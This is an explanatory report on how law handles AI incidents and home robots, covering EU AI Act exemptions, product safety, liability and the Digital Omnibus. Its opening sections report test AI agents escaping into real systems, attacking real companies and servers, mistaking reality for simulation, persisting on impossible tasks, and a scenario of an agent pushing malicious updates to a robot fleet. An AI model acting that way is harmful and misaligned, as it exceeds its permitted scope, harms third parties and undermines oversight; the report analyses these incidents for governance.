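Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test that reached real companies took place in real-world conditions. The AI companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, and that nobody planned these break-ins.

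The Commission has other arguments. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its EU and Californian duties, covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might get around human oversight. OpenAI also described only one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face as "pre-release"; the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption may therefore protect less than it appears to, though no court has yet decided.

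The same gap could matter for robots. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model in a humanoid robot, and the robot walks out of the laboratory and knocks somebody down. Injury law would still apply, but the Act's duty to report what the model did might not.

American officials acted sooner, using older powers that did not depend on an AI law. By 26 August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. This is some evidence that existing law can cope, but a demand for documents comes after the harm and sets no standard for the next test.

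In September the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported calls for stronger oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would welcome safety requirements for leading AI laboratories, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said development needed to slow down. A British parliamentary committee wanted a single independent AI regulator, but it was concerned about deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, so its report is weaker evidence of a response to the escapes. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer specialising in AI, said that governments lack the companies' technical expertise and knowledge of what happens inside the models. The British institute's 19 cases suggest that governments could partly remedy this by employing their own people to test models.

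### Would a robot do the same?

Some of these models already control robots. Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had identified as real, operated Anthropic's robot dog in June. Newer models related to the OpenAI ones have run a robot arm in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Anthropic is letting some laboratories and manufacturers try a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, so it evidently expects more of this work.

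At least two of the faults could carry over to robots. One is mistaking reality for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Robot models often practise in simulation before they control a real machine, and one that confused the two might treat a real child as part of the simulation.

The other fault is not giving up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in its test. These were 22% of all the problems, but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Robots in homes would also face many impossible tasks, such as fetching a cup from a locked cupboard. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, models that could not move a blade safely near someone's hand usually stopped or never started. That is a much better way to fail, and it is evidence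 against assuming that agents' persistence will carry over to robots.

Robots also lack most of what made the software agents dangerous. The agents worked in large numbers, shared discoveries instantly and attacked dozens of servers within hours. A robot can't copy itself. There are only tens of thousands of humanoids, and many of them are clumsy. The popular Unitree G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, so a misaligned one would soon have to recharge to keep operating.

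The comparison is less comforting if the agent attacks the robots' manufacturer, which it could do without first being in a robot. An agent that can steal passwords and take over a company's servers has some of the skills needed to send a malicious update to a whole fleet, as in RAND's scenario. The robots would still be slow and have limited battery life, but there could be thousands of them already inside people's homes.

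Rare failures also add up across a fleet. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If, purely for illustration, robots went wrong as often, and 1,000 of them did 50 tasks a day each, the result would be

1,000 × 50 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 2 failures a day.

The real rate could be far lower or higher, because household chores are nothing like hacking tests.

OpenAI's remedies would not suit robots without changes. A robot moving at one metre per second, the speed of Anthropic's runaway robot dog, would travel 35 metres in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for a halt. An hour to raise and check an alert is too long to prevent an accident such as a kettle tipping over. A household robot also can't work in a sandbox, because its job is to act on the real world, so the robot itself needs a brake.

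Robots should be easier to police in one respect, because someone hit by a robot will usually know at once, while two of Anthropic's victims did not know what had happened. Finding the cause could be harder, though. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents did because the tests left detailed written records. An injured person would need similar records from the robot, and the manufacturer might be the only one with them.

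## A home robot injures someone: which rules apply

Following an invented accident through the law is one way to check whether regulators are already behind. In February 2027, an elderly woman buys a humanoid robot for her flat. One company made the robot, and another developed the foundation model that plans its actions. In March she asks it for a cup of tea. She reaches for the mug while the robot is pouring, the robot keeps pouring, and boiling water scalds her hand. This is a malfunction, since nobody has hijacked the robot and it has no goals of its own.

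The law deals with the aftermath of this accident much better than with the period before it:

| Step | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety approval before sale | Empty: the maker certifies itself | Empty: the maker certifies itself | Unclear: the Machinery Regulation may not apply |
| Safety standard | Unclear: ISO 13482, voluntary | Unclear: BS EN ISO 13482, voluntary | Unclear: EN ISO 13482, voluntary |
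| Reporting the injury | Covered: Consumer Product Safety Act | Covered: General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | Covered: General Product Safety Regulation |
| Ordering a recall | Covered: Consumer Product Safety Commission | Covered: Office for Product Safety and Standards, local trading standards | Covered: national authorities |
| Making the robot maker pay | Covered: state injury law | Covered: Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Covered: Product Liability Directive |
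| Making the model developer pay | Unclear | Unclear | Covered, where national law is up to date |

### Approval before sale

A home robot doesn't need safety approval from any American agency. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 types of product, but manufacturers certify their own compliance with the applicable rules, and only children's products need outside testing, according to PolicyRisk. A product liability lawyer writing on the legal website Mondaq says regulators wrote the existing rules with Roombas and robot arms in mind. The FCC approves the robot's radio and now refuses new foreign-made models, but it doesn't check how well the robot does household tasks.

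British law is similar. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 forbid companies from selling unsafe consumer products, and leave each company to judge whether its own product is safe. Ministers could add rules for home robots under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 without a new act of Parliament.

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, shortly before the woman buys her robot. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines under it, but an independent body must assess a few types, including machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. If the AI model alone controls when the robot stops pouring, the robot may need an outside assessment, though lawyers could argue about whether a model that stays fixed after sale is "self-evolving". A robot with a simple sensor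 that stops the pour probably doesn't need one. This gives manufacturers a reason to fit the kind of independent safeguard that Barez recommends.

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that the EU's electrical or radio rules already cover, and a humanoid sold for housework could be one of these. But Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots and robotic lawnmowers. If a robot counts as machinery, the AI Act's high-risk rules largely don't apply to it, because the EU removed machinery from them in 2026.

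### The standard for a home robot

Safety standards are technical documents that committees of specialists agree on. Following them is normally voluntary, but it helps a company show that its product is safe.

The standard for a robot in a home is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. BSI, the British standards body, publishes the same text as *BS EN ISO 13482:2014* (2014). The standard applies to ground robots that travel at up to 20 km/h and excludes toys, medical devices and military machines (ISO, 2014). A BSI consumer guide lists falls, collisions and incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards. The scald would count as an incorrect decision, so the standard does at least cover it.

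ISO had a revised version of the standard in final draft in June 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revision names the right hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for those that arise from interaction between a robot and a person. For example, the woman's movement changes what the robot sees, and the robot's movement affects what she does next. A manufacturer could list "bad decision while pouring" as a hazard and take some precautions, but have no agreed test to show whether they were good enough. Lee adds that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended customers and may move or react differently from the people who write the standard.

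A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power could drop the robot, and anything it is carrying, such as a kettle, onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is developing a standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. When specialists proposed it, BSI recorded that no ISO standard for industrial robots of this type existed or was in preparation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. On that schedule, the standard would be published around the middle of 2028. The text was still a committee draft in June 2026. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* dates the start of the European version to January 2026.

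The new standard would not help the woman even if it were finished, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For household robots, ISO refers readers to existing standards such as ISO 13482. The committee is addressing the easier setting first, although most humanoids are going to other settings.

### Factories, roads and kitchens

Governments already have detailed rules for factory robots and, increasingly, for self-driving cars. Neither set transfers well to a kitchen.

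Factory rules assume that a cage keeps people away from the robot, but Lee points out that homes contain children, visitors, pets and clutter. Perlo and colleagues quote a requirement in the EU's Machinery Regulation that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For the woman's humanoid, the space is her whole flat and the task is whatever she asks for next. A manufacturer could define both so broadly that the requirement excludes nothing, or so narrowly that nobody would buy the robot. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook untrained users, a group that includes nearly everyone at home.

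Cars are a better comparison because they move among the public. But they mostly stay on roads, and governments had decades of experience licensing drivers and vehicles before any car drove itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on that experience. An approved company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives itself, in effect replacing the driver. Perlo and colleagues think this is a helpful precedent but note that home-care robots have no such foundation to build on.

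Germany's liability rule for highly automated vehicles could work badly for home robots. According to Perlo and colleagues, a vehicle's "keeper", roughly its owner, is strictly liable for injuries it causes. That makes sense when the victim is a stranger in the street. But if a kitchen robot scalds the hand of the woman who keeps it, the rule would make her responsible for her own injury.

Under AV STEP, a proposed US programme, manufacturers of automated vehicles would share details of their training, operation and oversight. Perlo and colleagues would like to extend the idea to other robots but can't say which agency would run it. They also find drone rules only partly useful, because EU law requires every drone flight to have a remote pilot who takes responsibility for it, and a home robot making tea has no such pilot.

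### Reporting the scald and recalling the robot

The law helps the woman much more after the accident than before it. In the US, Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of learning that a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC relies on these notices partly because it is small. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* reports that the agency requested funding for 459 full-time employees in 2026, down from about 545 in 2024. The requested staff would amount to about one employee for every 33 types of product.

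One scald might not trigger the American duty, since the manufacturer could conclude that the woman's sudden movement was to blame. Britain's 2005 regulations leave similar room for judgement, because a company must notify the authorities once it knows that its product is unsafe. The European Union's rule depends less on the company's judgement. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the General Product Safety Regulation, requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a product killed someone or seriously harmed their health. According to European Commission slides, this duty also covers products with their own safety laws, so the manufacturer must report a serious scald whether or not the robot counts as machinery.

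Authorities in all three places can also force a recall. The CPSC usually negotiates one but can order it after a hearing. On 25 November 2026, the CPSC announced in its *News Releases* that a federal court had dismissed Amazon's challenge to an order making the company responsible for hazardous goods that other firms sold through its warehouses. The ruling should help the agency if it can't reach a robot's foreign manufacturer. In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards or a local trading standards department can serve a recall notice, and each EU country has authorities with similar powers.

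But these duties and powers apply mainly to the finished product, which is a problem when the fault lies in a shared AI model. If ten manufacturers use the same model, each might report one scald, in different countries, without anyone connecting them. Recalling one make would leave the other nine in use with the same fault.

### Who pays in the US and the UK

American injury law varies by state, but the woman could usually argue in three ways that the robot was defective. The lawyer on Mondaq thinks all three apply to home robots, but imperfectly. A manufacturing defect means that her robot was made differently from the rest, so this argument fails if every copy of the software would have made the same mistake. The company can easily guard against a failure-to-warn claim by printing "keep hands clear" in the manual. The remaining argument is a design defect, for which she would probably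 have to show that a safer design was practical, such as one with a sensor that stops the pour when a hand comes near.

The lawyer describes the robot's design as "an evolving neural network that rewrites itself", which would make a design defect very hard to identify. That is probably too pessimistic, because today's models mostly change when a company installs an update. An expert could therefore work out which version was running and test it.

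Suing the model developer would be harder, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. They are more used to dividing blame between a user and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla, whose Autopilot software was steering, and the rest on the driver. A jury could likewise put some of the blame on the woman for reaching for the mug, though drinking tea requires less vigilance than driving.

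In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took care. The woman would have to prove the defect, and the company could avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. The act defines a product as goods or electricity. The robot and the software inside it clearly qualify, but an AI model that another company supplies over the internet may not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing these rules in 2025.

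Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU's new liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A resident scalded in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim than one scalded in Liverpool.

### Who pays in the EU

Those new rules are the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. *The new product liability*, by A&O Shearman, explains that the directive counts software as a product, including AI systems. The woman would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused her injury, but she would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

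She could claim from the robot maker, and also from the model developer if the model made the robot defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. Each of them can owe her the full amount. Suppose a court values her injury at €50,000 but finds her 20% to blame for reaching under the kettle:

€50,000 × (1 − 0.2) = €40,000.

She could collect the whole €40,000 from the importer, which would then have to recover what it could from the other companies. The 20% is generous to the companies, because courts must take foreseeable use into account, and reaching for one's own tea is very foreseeable. They also can't avoid paying her by putting a disclaimer in the robot's terms of use.

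Proof is normally the hard part because the companies hold the robot's records. Once the woman has a plausible claim, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if they fail to do so, or if there was an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. The robot maker might reply that the robot poured correctly and that the hand moved. She could still ask the court to presume a defect by showing that one was likely and that the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

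They could also argue that science was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This could become an important defence for AI, because nobody can test a robot in every kitchen. It looks weak in this case, since Zhang and colleagues had already published evidence that models often write dangerous plans for harmless requests. The model developer has another defence if it can attribute the defect to the robot's design, for example a camera that could not see beneath the spout. A company that still controls the software can't avoid liability by arguing that a later update caused the fault, or that it never sent the update that would have fixed it.

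If a hacker had caused the scald, the robot maker would still owe the full amount, provided poor security had made the robot defective. Liability would shift if the woman's grandson had installed a different model without the robot maker's consent. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that the company that made a defective component is then liable for it, if the component is itself a product. She might get nothing from the developer if the model was free, open-source software written outside any business, because the directive exempts such software.

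On paper, the EU has decided who pays, but most of its member countries are behind in adopting the rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws and the other twelve were further behind. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) is too optimistic in arguing that lateness "delays procedure, not exposure". In a country that misses the deadline, the woman might have to use the older rules, although judges must interpret these in line with the directive as far as they can. The Commission has also withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over carelessness.

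Robots that companies put on the market by 8 December 2026 stay under the old rules, so people injured by some of the robots in use will have weaker protection for years. However, according to DataGuidance, substantially modifying a robot through a software update or its AI system's continued learning counts as putting it on the market again. An update that installs a major new AI model could therefore bring an old robot under the new law.

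### What Perlo and colleagues would add

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four classes, and a scald belongs to the first, physical risks, which include both accidents and deliberate attacks. Informational risks are invasion of privacy, as when a robot records the flat while looking for a mug, and misinformation. Economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Social risks include bias, unclear liability, loss of trust and people becoming too attached to their robots.

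They then compared the list with laws on conventional robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents. These laws covered physical and informational risks most, and barely addressed the economic risks or emotional attachment. For physical safety, they identified three main gaps: no suitable process for certifying different kinds of robot, few reliable tests on which to base a certificate, and vague rules on monitoring robots after sale. For example, an EU requirement that it be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" could mean that a person steers the robot in real time or that a company sends an update a month later.

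They also call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep certain safety data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. These periods differ but don't conflict, since a company that keeps everything for a year complies with both.

Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to certify robots before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing its training, its test results and the settings it was designed for, and governments could make it illegal to use the robot outside those settings. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face lighter testing than a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues doubt that today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, could do this testing.

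Their most useful proposal for the woman in the kitchen is a "black box" that records what the robot sensed, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. Disclosure orders are of little use if nobody saved the evidence. They admit that hackers could steal the recordings, in this case video of her home.

On liability, they suggest naming one responsible company for each robot, as Britain does for self-driving cars. This would help most in the US, where the model developer's status is uncertain, and less in the EU, where the new directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from either company. They also warn that relying too heavily on product liability could discourage manufacturers from making useful robots, because they can't predict how courts will apply old law to autonomous machines. Certification might reduce that uncertainty, but a slow or expensive scheme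 could discourage them too.

### Is governance lag the biggest risk?

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes the broadest complaint about slow regulators. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, describes three kinds of lag. Observational lag is the time before governments can see where robots work and what changes as a result. Institutional lag is the time they then take to respond, and a speech or consultation doesn't count as a response. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the people who lose out.

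The paper is mainly about jobs. In one example, robots take over carrying goods in a warehouse while people keep picking and packing them. Official statistics would show the same number of workers in the same occupation, even though their hours and tasks had changed. Liu wants large users of robots to report such changes and governments to start a review once the figures cross a threshold. For example, a review could start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu says these numbers are only illustrative.

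The paper offers little evidence that regulators are behind. It contains no new data. Its deployment figures, such as the 295,045 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2024, are for conventional machines, and Liu concedes that direct data on robots running general models "remain thin". Liu also doesn't measure governance lag against other risks. The claim that it is the "biggest" rests on the argument that slow government makes every other harm harder to detect and limit, which is plausible but would be true of almost any new technology. Liu denies that there is a "regulatory vacuum" and lists machinery law and robot standards as covering physical hazards. The scald case mostly supports this, except for the doubts about approval and standards.

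Observational lag is still useful for understanding injuries, because a government can't calculate how often humanoids hurt people in homes if it doesn't know how many are there.

Research also has gaps. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety, including collision avoidance and falls. Cybersecurity, standards and social or ethical questions received less attention. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from where the danger lies. But the limited work on standards matters here, because a committee will struggle to adopt the test methods Lee wants if few people are developing them.

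### The case for relying on general law

The scald case supports the view that special robot rules are premature. Legislators wrote product safety and liability law broadly so that it would cover things they had not imagined. A judge can apply it to a tea-making robot that pours boiling water on its owner without needing a robot statute.

Courts have dealt with robot injuries for decades. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage area to fetch parts. In 1983 a jury applied ordinary injury law and ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

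But a lawsuit comes after the injury. The prospect of paying damages encourages manufacturers to be careful, though this incentive is weaker for a start-up that expects to go bankrupt before the claims arrive. The EU directive deals with insolvent companies only by allowing countries to set up compensation schemes.

Few injuries from AI-driven humanoids are on record, and the best-known incidents happened at public events. In February 2025 a Unitree humanoid at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. Nobody was hurt, and the organisers blamed a robot failure. In June 2026 a Unitree G1 kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show (Herda, 2026, *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*). According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), the robot was demonstrating martial arts in China, the kick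 was accidental and the episode ended well. No recall appears to have followed either incident.

Two other cases show how blame can shift after an accident. A chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a Moscow tournament in 2022, and a chess official said the boy had moved too soon. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, alleged in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

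The short list is weaker reassurance than it looks, because so few humanoids work in homes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of them spent a year in homes without a serious injury. If the true risk were three serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year, a clean record would still happen about one time in twenty:

0.997 to the 1,000th power ≈ 0.05.

A year without serious injuries would not rule out a rate close to 3 per 1,000 robots a year. At that rate, a million robots would seriously injure about 3,000 people a year.

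Regulators have more power over self-driving cars than over home robots. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and the company recalled 950 cars to change their software. California could act that quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas the maker of the tea-pouring humanoid would not.

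## The EU takes machinery out of its AI law's high-risk rules

In 2024 the EU passed a law that would have put extra duties on the makers of some AI-driven robots. In July 2026, before those duties took effect, it exempted machinery from them and told the European Commission to write replacements by August 2028. Machinery makers say the change cut duplicate paperwork without removing any real protection. Trade unions say it left workers waiting for safeguards the EU had already promised.

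### The original plan for robots

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses and leaves most others largely alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses. A company that sells a high-risk system has to assess its risks, check the training data, document the design, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. After the sale it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

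An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex I of the Act lists the safety laws for these products in two sections. Makers of products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, must satisfy both the AI Act and the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers write the AI requirements into the product's own law instead. Machinery was the first entry in Section A.

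The original rules treated a robot's AI as high-risk only if it was a "safety component" or was itself the product, and the product needed a safety assessment by an outside body. Whether an AI-driven robot needs that assessment depends mainly on whether a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning. For example, a factory arm with no cage might use a camera system that has learned to recognise people and slows the arm when one comes near. That system would have been high-risk if it counted as self-evolving. An AI model that only helped the arm sort parts faster would not have been. Because the meaning of "self-evolving" is open to argument, nobody can say exactly how many robots the original rules would have covered.

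### From proposal to law

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025, according to BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Much of it was about delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would check compliance were both late. The original proposal does not seem to have included taking machinery out of the high-risk rules, since its title, as it appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names only the AI Act and an aviation law.

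The European Parliament wanted to go much further. On 26 March 2026 it voted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, according to *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) by ZVEI, which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry and supported the move. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that national governments had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. Talks between the two sides opened on 28 April and collapsed over the proposed move at about two the next morning, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Even Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, Brando Benifei, had doubts about moving every sector, which he said would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics".

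On 7 May, negotiators agreed to move machinery to Section B and keep lifts, toys, medical devices and the other products in Section A. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The same package banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, so the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about machinery. The Council, where national governments vote, approved the deal on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July.

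### What changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for everyone and moved those for machinery into a different law.

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product such as a lift, toy or medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
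| Part of a machine | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the legal text, lists them as "Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112". They cover classification, real-world testing and closing provisions such as transition periods. None requires a robot maker to check training data or keep logs. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the basis for the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, stay in place.

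The Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a detailed rule that it makes under powers in an existing law. These requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, according to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). The delegated act must give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Parliament or the Council can block it but can't rewrite it.

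That instruction is fairly strict, but it covers only the duties of companies that make high-risk AI, not those of organisations that use it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds the companies that make and sell machines, so this duty may never come back for robots.

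The omnibus also redefined "safety component". AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The exception is important for robots that run on foundation models. A model that plans how to make tea is there for convenience, but somebody may get scalded if it fails, so it should still count as a safety component. (It would be high-risk only if the robot also needed an outside assessment.)

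VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, had asked for a narrower definition that would generally have excluded any component "necessary in order for that product to function". A humanoid can't function without the model that plans its actions, so the model would probably have been excluded, however dangerous its failures. Lawmakers did not adopt this wording, which VDMA had taken from the Machinery Regulation. The two laws therefore now define the same term differently, and the Commission will have to reconcile them.

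### Which robots are affected

In the meantime, robot makers must still obey machinery law, which from 20 January 2027 will be the Machinery Regulation. The regulation covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on safety at work. The regulation's requirements on movement space, human correction and record-keeping will therefore apply to self-evolving machines well before the delegated act is due. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that manufacturers must assess risks even where no official standard exists yet, and should consider the current state of science if they want to avoid liability.

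The effect of the omnibus depends on the robot:

| Robot | Under the original AI Act | Now | Duties until August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caged factory arm with a fixed program | Not high-risk | No change | Machinery law |
| Uncaged factory arm that uses learned vision to avoid people | High-risk if the vision system is self-evolving | Waiting for the delegated act | Machinery law, with an outside assessment from January 2027 if self-evolving |
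| Warehouse vehicle with AI emergency braking | High-risk if the braking system is self-evolving | Waiting for the delegated act | As for the uncaged arm |
| Home humanoid that counts as machinery | High-risk if a safety function is self-evolving | Waiting for the delegated act | As for the uncaged arm, plus consumer product safety law |
| Home humanoid that counts as a household appliance | Unclear | Probably not high-risk | Electrical or radio rules, plus consumer product safety law |
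| Surgical robot | High-risk from August 2027 | High-risk from August 2028 | Medical device law |

The omnibus makes no difference to most industrial robots, which are in the top row. For the warehouse vehicle, the software around it may be high-risk for another reason. If that software assigns tasks to human pickers and monitors their work, it is a tool for managing workers, which the Act treats as a sensitive use. The software's maker will then have to comply from December 2027, eight months before the deadline for rules on the vehicle's brakes.

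A home humanoid could escape the high-risk rules whether lawyers classify it as machinery or as a household appliance with a wireless connection. If it is machinery, its maker waits for the delegated act. If it is an appliance, the EU's radio equipment law, which is still in Section A, may cover it. But the omnibus added that a product doesn't qualify as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. A humanoid that needed one only because of its Wi-Fi would therefore be exempt, even though the danger comes from its hands.

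The rules for a robot now depend heavily on its legal category. A company could use similar arms and vision software in a surgical robot and a welding robot. The surgical robot would come directly under the AI Act in August 2028, while the rules for the welding robot would depend on what the Commission had written by then.

Another problem is that robots already on sale when the new rules start may be exempt from them. For products still under the AI Act, the omnibus lets a company keep selling a model without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold even one unit before the start date. The exemption lasts until the design changes significantly. The Commission has not said whether machinery will get the same treatment. If it does, a manufacturer could launch a humanoid in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years, adding to the number of robots in use that the new rules don't cover. A robot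 that depends on frequent new AI models would probably lose the exemption sooner.

### Who asked for it

On 12 March 2026, two weeks before Parliament's vote, 48 trade associations sent lawmakers a letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). It asked them to move all products that already had their own safety laws from Section A to Section B, and to quickly pass a separate law postponing the deadlines. The signatories included CECIMO (manufacturing technology), CECE (construction equipment), EUnited (engineering), and Germany's BDI and ZVEI.

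VDMA argued in its own paper that "at least" machinery had to move. It would rather have kept the original rules than accept a halfway solution, which it thought might cause even more confusion. According to IAPP, Siemens, which makes industrial equipment and software, told Politico that the reform had to deliver on "stopping double regulation".

Ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, jointly asked for less. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported that they wanted the EU to clarify the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, went further at the opening of the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April, promising to push "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from the current rules (Reuters, 2026). Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026)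 reported that the German government had hoped for more but would approve the deal.

The lobbying almost certainly mattered. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), the association's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, welcomed the deal, saying "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry". Trade associations have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since their members pay for it. But moving machinery was one of the letter's main requests and apparently not part of the Commission's proposal. The associations did not get most of what they asked for, because the deal moved no other sector.

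### What the duplication cost

The industry group ZVEI argues that robot makers would have faced two overlapping assessments, one under the AI Act and one under machinery law. Few assessment bodies were approved to do the AI work, and official standards were mostly missing. Without those standards, manufacturers often can't certify their own products, so they would have had to wait for one of the few approved assessors.

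The shortage was real, and the omnibus gives late standards as a reason for the delay. The duplication is more doubtful. The AI Act already let companies combine the two procedures, though ZVEI replies that this left the overlapping requirements in place. One recital in the EU's own text says the AI Act deals with AI-specific risks and complements product law "without duplicating" it, while another says that applying the Act together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

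The cost figures vary even more. In its letter, DIGITALEUROPE cites a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €319,000 to make one high-risk system comply, and then up to €150,000 a year. ZVEI quotes the same €319,000, but also a Commission estimate of only €23,850 to €40,400 for a company that can build on its existing management systems. Many machinery makers have such systems, so the lower range may be closer to what they would pay, although ZVEI thinks the true cost is higher.

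The number of machines sold makes a big difference too. Suppose a company sells 50 units of a specialised industrial robot:

€319,000 ÷ 50 = €6,380 each

€40,400 ÷ 50 = €808 each.

For a home robot that sells 5,000 units, the same costs come to about €64 and €8 per robot. ZVEI's argument that the rules would discourage industrial AI is therefore strongest for specialised machines made in small numbers and weak for a mass-market humanoid, which will also operate around more untrained people.

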